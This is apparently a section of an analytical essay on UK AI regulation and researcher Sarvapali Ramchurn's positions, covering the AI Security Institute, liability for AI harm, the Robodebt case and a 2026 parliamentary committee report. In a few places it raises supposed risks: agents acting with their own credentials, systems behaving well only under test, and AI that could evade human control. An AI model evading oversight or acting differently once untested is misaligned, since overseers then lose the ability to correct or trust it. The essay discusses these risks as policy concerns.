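The disagreement over priorities matters in practice because the state has to decide what its own experts will examine. The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

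In their evidence to the Joint Committee in September 2025, Kiden, Ramchurn and their colleagues called the government's continued support for the institute a step in the right direction. But they objected that it concentrates on misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and so neglects bias and the protection of marginalised and vulnerable groups. Their best point is that a government or company can violate people's rights with a "perfectly safe" tool. For instance, a facial age estimation tool could pass every security test and still classify a traumatised child seeking asylum as an adult.

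The AI Security Institute's work is somewhat broader than this criticism suggests. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announces grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects that aim to protect infrastructure and social systems, such as healthcare and financial markets, from disruption by AI. The grants total £4 million at most, little more than RAi UK gave to a single keystone project. Protecting a hospital's systems from disruption also differs from making sure that they treat patients fairly.

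It is not obvious that one institute should do both. Experts in dangerous capabilities may have little to add on discrimination law, which other public bodies already enforce. Dividing the work this way succeeds only if those bodies cover the rest, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in 2026 that no single body coordinates them and that people can suffer harm without redress. So Kiden and colleagues had found a real gap, though the institute may not be the right body to fill it.

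### The case against his 2023 claim

Those who put frontier risk first argue that an irreversible disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely, because nobody could learn from it afterwards. They can also point to how much AI has changed since 2023. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Bengio said the most consequential change of the past year was the rise of agents that can plan and act with their own credentials and internet access, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Safety experts at the summit warned that governments might be unprepared.

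In his May 2025 slides, Ramchurn predicted fully autonomous, personalised agents and "agentic meshes" that connect many of them. The dangers he saw in this were threats to privacy and autonomy, and bias in systems that one country builds for itself. He did not list loss of human control. He also told his audience that people who did not get involved with AI would lose out.

Bengio's warning weakens the most defensible reading of the June remark, which is that the public had no reason to fear AI as it was then. Reassurance about chatbots that only answered prompts does not apply to agents that act on their own. However, the warning does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

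Ramchurn and his colleagues noted in 2004 that good behaviour under strict rules is poor evidence of behaviour without them. If so, an agent that does well in tests could still cause harm once it has credentials and internet access.

Discussion of the subject has spread well beyond the researchers who signed the 2023 statement, to policy analysts outside the AI field. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House in December, Krasodomski (2026) urges the UK to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI. This advice does not show how likely such a loss is.

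Ramchurn does not appear to have answered these arguments in print, or to have repeated or withdrawn his claim about humanity. He has had occasions to discuss the claim, including a November 2024 keynote in Virginia on preventing irresponsible AI, which Responsible AI UK advertised in *Preventing Irresponsible AI* (2024), and a video he recorded for Responsible AI UK's *Reflections from India AI Summit 2026 and Responsible AI Workshop in Delhi*. His contribution to the September 2026 post on Anthropic suggests that he now pays more attention to frontier models, but someone can want these models assessed without expecting them to threaten humanity.

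## What regulation has he called for?

Most of the evidence about Ramchurn's views on regulation comes from documents he signed with many others, so it shows what he endorsed but not necessarily what he would have written alone. The signatories call for much more law than the UK has, including requirements to give reasons for automated decisions and to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, as well as clear rules about who pays when AI causes harm.

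Ramchurn has been less specific when speaking for himself. He has said that AI should be accountable and has complained about the government's priorities, but he does not appear to have said publicly which laws he would pass. His 2021 article on human-AI partnerships comes closest. It recommends keeping traceable records of decisions, but offers this as advice to system designers rather than as a proposed law.

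### The TAS Hub's answer to the 2023 white paper

In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. It proposed no new AI law at first, but said it might later legally require regulators to take the principles into account.

In the TAS Hub's response, *AI regulation*, Krook and colleagues ask for stronger transparency rules wherever an automated decision directly affects someone's life or livelihood. They think it is not enough for an organisation to disclose that it uses AI. It should also explain the decision, including which variables the algorithm considered, so that the person can challenge it and outsiders can look for systematic bias.

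One of their examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients with no lawful basis. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second, the software would assign them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. The scheme would then demand some of the benefits back.

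Krook and colleagues value the wrongful notices at A$1.2 billion and the settlement at A$1.8 billion. The first figure is too low. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment approving the settlement, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The settlement total consists mostly of these debts, which the government cancelled or refunded, plus A$112 million in compensation. The response's claim that the scheme cost more than its supposed benefit is therefore misleading, since most of the "cost" was money the government had never been entitled to. The example still supports the demand for reasons, because anyone who saw the calculation could have pointed out the mistake.

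Explanations would have helped less in Rotterdam, where an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud was biased against foreign nationals and people who could not speak Dutch. The explanation given to one claimant might look sensible, and only someone comparing many cases would see the bias. Krook and colleagues therefore want audits as well. They also cite the hub's own research, which found that explanations can make performance worse when users differ in expertise.

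They apply the same reasoning to redress. People mostly have to challenge AI through their individual data protection rights, but a job applicant may not know that software rejected them, let alone have money for a lawyer. The response recommends relying more on continuous monitoring and independent assurance, meaning checks by outsiders with no stake in the result. It also suggests a central reporting scheme like the Yellow Card, which the medicines regulator uses to collect reports of injuries from drugs and medical devices.

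### Stronger regulators and "safe enough" models

Krook and colleagues support a legal duty on regulators to consider the five principles, but they want it to be flexible, with exceptions, because AI affects each sector differently. They also suggest periodic reviews. Each exception would reduce what the duty adds to the voluntary arrangement.

They are firmer about staff, and urge the government to help regulators recruit and train more technical experts on AI. Regulators said they had too few at a workshop the hub held on 22 May 2023. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, and in February 2026 regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they still needed more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since made a similar argument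 from history in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said early laws protecting child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and in 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

The response's most demanding proposal would require companies to provide documents proving that a foundation model is "safe enough" before releasing it. The documents would disclose the data used and the model's performance, and assess its likely impact. Independent auditors would then decide whether the model met set safety thresholds. Krook and colleagues compare this arrangement with the work of the US Food and Drug Administration.

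They do not say what level of safety would be enough. The proposal is also in some tension with Ramchurn's earlier warning that standard tests can give "false confidence" about systems that work with people. However, the response also calls for testing after release, which would catch some of what the first tests missed.

Krook and colleagues propose the Digital Markets Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority, as the regulator. They would give it more resources and let it write rules on disclosure, performance and computing power. The unit's knowledge of powerful technology firms would be useful, but its expertise is in competition, and a model can be dangerous even in a perfectly competitive market.

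Krook and colleagues also agree that measuring compute, the computing power that goes into a model, could help to govern foundation models, though they concede that there is no standard way to measure it. They mainly want to know how much energy models use and whether rich companies are pulling further ahead. In debates about frontier AI, people usually propose compute as a rough sign that a model may have dangerous abilities.

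### The argument over a light touch

The government favoured light regulation for economic reasons. It hoped that companies building foundation models would revive the UK's flat productivity, and feared that giving them too much responsibility early on would place "undue burdens on businesses". This worry is reasonable, because strict rules could entrench the large firms whose power Ramchurn distrusts. A start-up with ten employees cannot afford the lawyers and auditors that those firms can.

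Krook and colleagues reply that loose principles let each company choose the interpretation that makes its own product look best. They argue that if the law requires little of developers, the businesses that adapt and use their models will also escape responsibility more easily, and a person injured by a model's mistake might have nobody to sue. They urge the government to replace light-touch regulation with a "more systematic, adaptive and proactive approach", and cite Hinton's warnings in support.

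This is a good argument for settling responsibility early, but it does not address the worry about cost. The response does not estimate the cost of the documents and audits it proposes. It would also require a safety review from businesses that build foundation models and from those that use them, many of which are small.

### From the UN to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The 2024 response to the UN called for investment in less well-equipped regions, extending the concern about capacity to a global scale. A country without its own experts would struggle to check what foreign AI companies told it. British regulators had described a less severe version of this problem at the hub's workshop.

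Ramchurn also signed RAi UK's response to the government's consultation on copyright and AI, which dealt with the use of protected work to train models. In the programme's 2025 evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Kiden and colleagues object that the government treats copyright as a barrier to innovation, when the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their work. Their argument makes copyright a human rights issue as well as a commercial one, though it does not settle how much creators should be able to charge or forbid.

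In much of that evidence, Kiden and colleagues criticise the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services. They welcome its aims but find too little in it about rights. The plan proposes public datasets for AI research without explaining how officials would respect the consent of people whose data they had already collected for other purposes. It promises to retrain workers, but many lost jobs will not be replaced by AI jobs, and some workers will lack the qualifications for the AI jobs that exist. It also offers people no way to appeal against a decision made with AI, and no outside body to protect their rights.

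They add that growth, competitiveness and trust "are not proxies for human rights protections". This is clearer than some of Ramchurn's own remarks about trust. The public could trust a system that treats a minority unfairly, especially if most people never experience it.

The plan's method for public services is to scan for promising tools, pilot them quickly and expand those that work. Kiden and colleagues think this could conflict with UKRI's guidance on responsible innovation, under which researchers should consult the people a technology will affect. They ask for caution rather than a ban even on facial age estimation of asylum seekers, which could misjudge the age of children who look older because of trauma or malnutrition.

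Ramchurn and his colleagues want separate rules for different sectors. They say insurance or compensation might be enough where AI does minor harm in a less critical field, but in healthcare and aviation, acting without knowing the consequences should count as a breach of duty. The distinction is sensible, but the same general-purpose model can answer a patient's question and plan a holiday, so the rules would have to apply to each use rather than to the product.

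Kiden and colleagues also want discussions about regulation to begin while designers are still deciding what to build, when changes are easiest. They suggest bringing designers, policymakers and the public together to imagine good and bad futures and plan for them. This is their answer to a question about how regulation could keep pace with AI agents, but they do not discuss what is new about agents. This is surprising because Ramchurn, one of the group, has studied agents for over twenty years.

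### Who is liable when an update goes wrong?

Kiden and colleagues say most about liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm. They argue that liability should cover an AI system's whole life, from design to maintenance, because developers keep updating the software and users keep changing its settings. Harm can rarely be traced to one person or company.

They distinguish potential causes, which could have produced a harm, from the actual cause in a particular case. In their example, harm follows a software update across the UK. The developer is the obvious suspect and is probably liable in most cases, but one user's settings may turn out to have triggered the failure.

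In a hypothetical example, a company updates the software in thousands of home heating controllers. Some owners have chosen a setting that saves energy when the house is empty. On a cold night, the new software turns the heating off completely in those homes, and the pipes freeze.

| Owner's setting | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No damage | No damage |
| Save energy when empty | No damage | Pipes freeze |

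Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. The pipes would have survived if either the update or the setting had been absent, so both were causes, and the test is not enough to determine who should pay. We also have to judge what each side should have done. The company offered the setting and could have tested the update with it, while the owners had no reason to expect any change, so the company should probably pay. The case would be harder if an owner had ignored a clear warning about frost.

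Kiden and colleagues use the term backward-looking accountability for finding which action, at which time, led to the harm. In this example, that means working out what happened that night. Forward-looking responsibility means managing risks to prevent future harm. Here, someone would be responsible for testing every setting before the next update, and the update might go to a few hundred homes first.

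The distinction draws on research that Ramchurn co-wrote. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022), on which he is the last of seven authors, is a position paper that sets out a research agenda rather than a finished method. It argues that AI systems and the people who oversee them should be able to work out who is responsible for a future task and who was responsible for a past failure. It focuses particularly on responsibility gaps, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but each member's share is unclear. One proposed solution is to calculate degrees of responsibility.

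Kiden and colleagues describe research on automated reasoning as "a robust foundation" for such disputes, which seems optimistic. The heating case is easy because it has two known causes and four known possible outcomes. Nobody can list every cause and outcome for a large language model, whose answer may depend on everything a user has typed. The developer would also hold many of the records an injured user would need.

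The TAS Hub's 2023 response suggests a simpler remedy for high-risk systems when the evidence does not show who was responsible. Companies would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay without proof that they were at fault, and there would be compulsory insurance and compensation funds like those for oil pollution. The owners of the frozen pipes would then be paid without waiting for an investigation. But a shared fund could make companies careless unless those with worse records paid more into it. The two approaches are compatible, since investigators could still trace the causes after the victims were paid, but the 2025 evidence mentions insurance and compensation only for minor harm.

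### What the Joint Committee recommended

The Committee published its report on 14 September 2026. It called for a dedicated AI Bill, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights explained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). Several of its proposals resemble those Ramchurn had signed, but most go further:

| Subject | TAS Hub response, 2023 | RAi UK evidence, 2025 | Committee report, 2026 |
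|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Reasons for decisions that affect lives | A way to appeal against AI decisions | A duty to disclose the use of AI and explain its purpose |
| Before release | Documents and audits showing a model is "safe enough" | Talks about regulation at the design stage | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| Oversight | A stronger Digital Markets Unit and better coordination | An outside body to protect rights | A single AI regulator with power to impose sanctions |
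| Responsibility | Strict liability, insurance or funds for high-risk AI | Clear rules for harm with several possible causes | Checks at every stage, graded by role and risk |
| Bans | None | None | Some uses, and AI that could escape human control |

The Committee is also more critical of developers than Kiden and colleagues are. Its report says that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Kiden and colleagues focus more on how responsibility can shift between developers, owners and users.

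The biggest difference is in the last row. The Committee would prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. The evidence Ramchurn signed for the human rights inquiry was mainly about discrimination, consent and redress.

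These similarities do not show that RAi UK influenced the Committee. The Committee received more than 70 written submissions, held ten sessions with witnesses and had its own specialist adviser, the legal scholar Karen Yeung. It also questioned legal experts about liability in a separate session, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Many people were asking for an AI law and a stronger regulator, and the summary of the Committee's report does not attribute any of the report's proposals to RAi UK.

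### The law in December 2026

The UK still has no general AI law. Businesses that use AI must follow existing laws on data protection, equality and consumer protection, and the rules of their own sector. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised legislation for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a Bill. The promised legislation might have done little about the harms Ramchurn puts first. One witness told the Committee that the government had described the Bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to another UK Parliament transcript.

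Ministers have not committed to a particular approach. In September 2026 Narayan told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government replied to the Joint Committee on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the reply emphasised the role of existing regulators. This is close to the position of the 2023 white paper.

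Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on international principles should come before a national AI law. He hopes the G20 countries will in November 2027 adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering human oversight, incident reporting and independent evaluation. There is no timetable for a UK Bill.

MPs are still pressing for one. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the UK's protection against the risks of frontier AI. The gaps include the lack of safety evidence before release and inadequate rules on liability and redress, both of which the TAS Hub had raised in 2023. The AI Security Institute can test new models before release only if companies agree.

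Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since argued that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models. This is a serious objection to requiring "safe enough" documents from American developers, who could release their models elsewhere first. It is a much weaker objection to the other requests Ramchurn has signed, because a British council or employer could give people reasons for its decisions, and a British regulator could hire more engineers, whatever other countries did.
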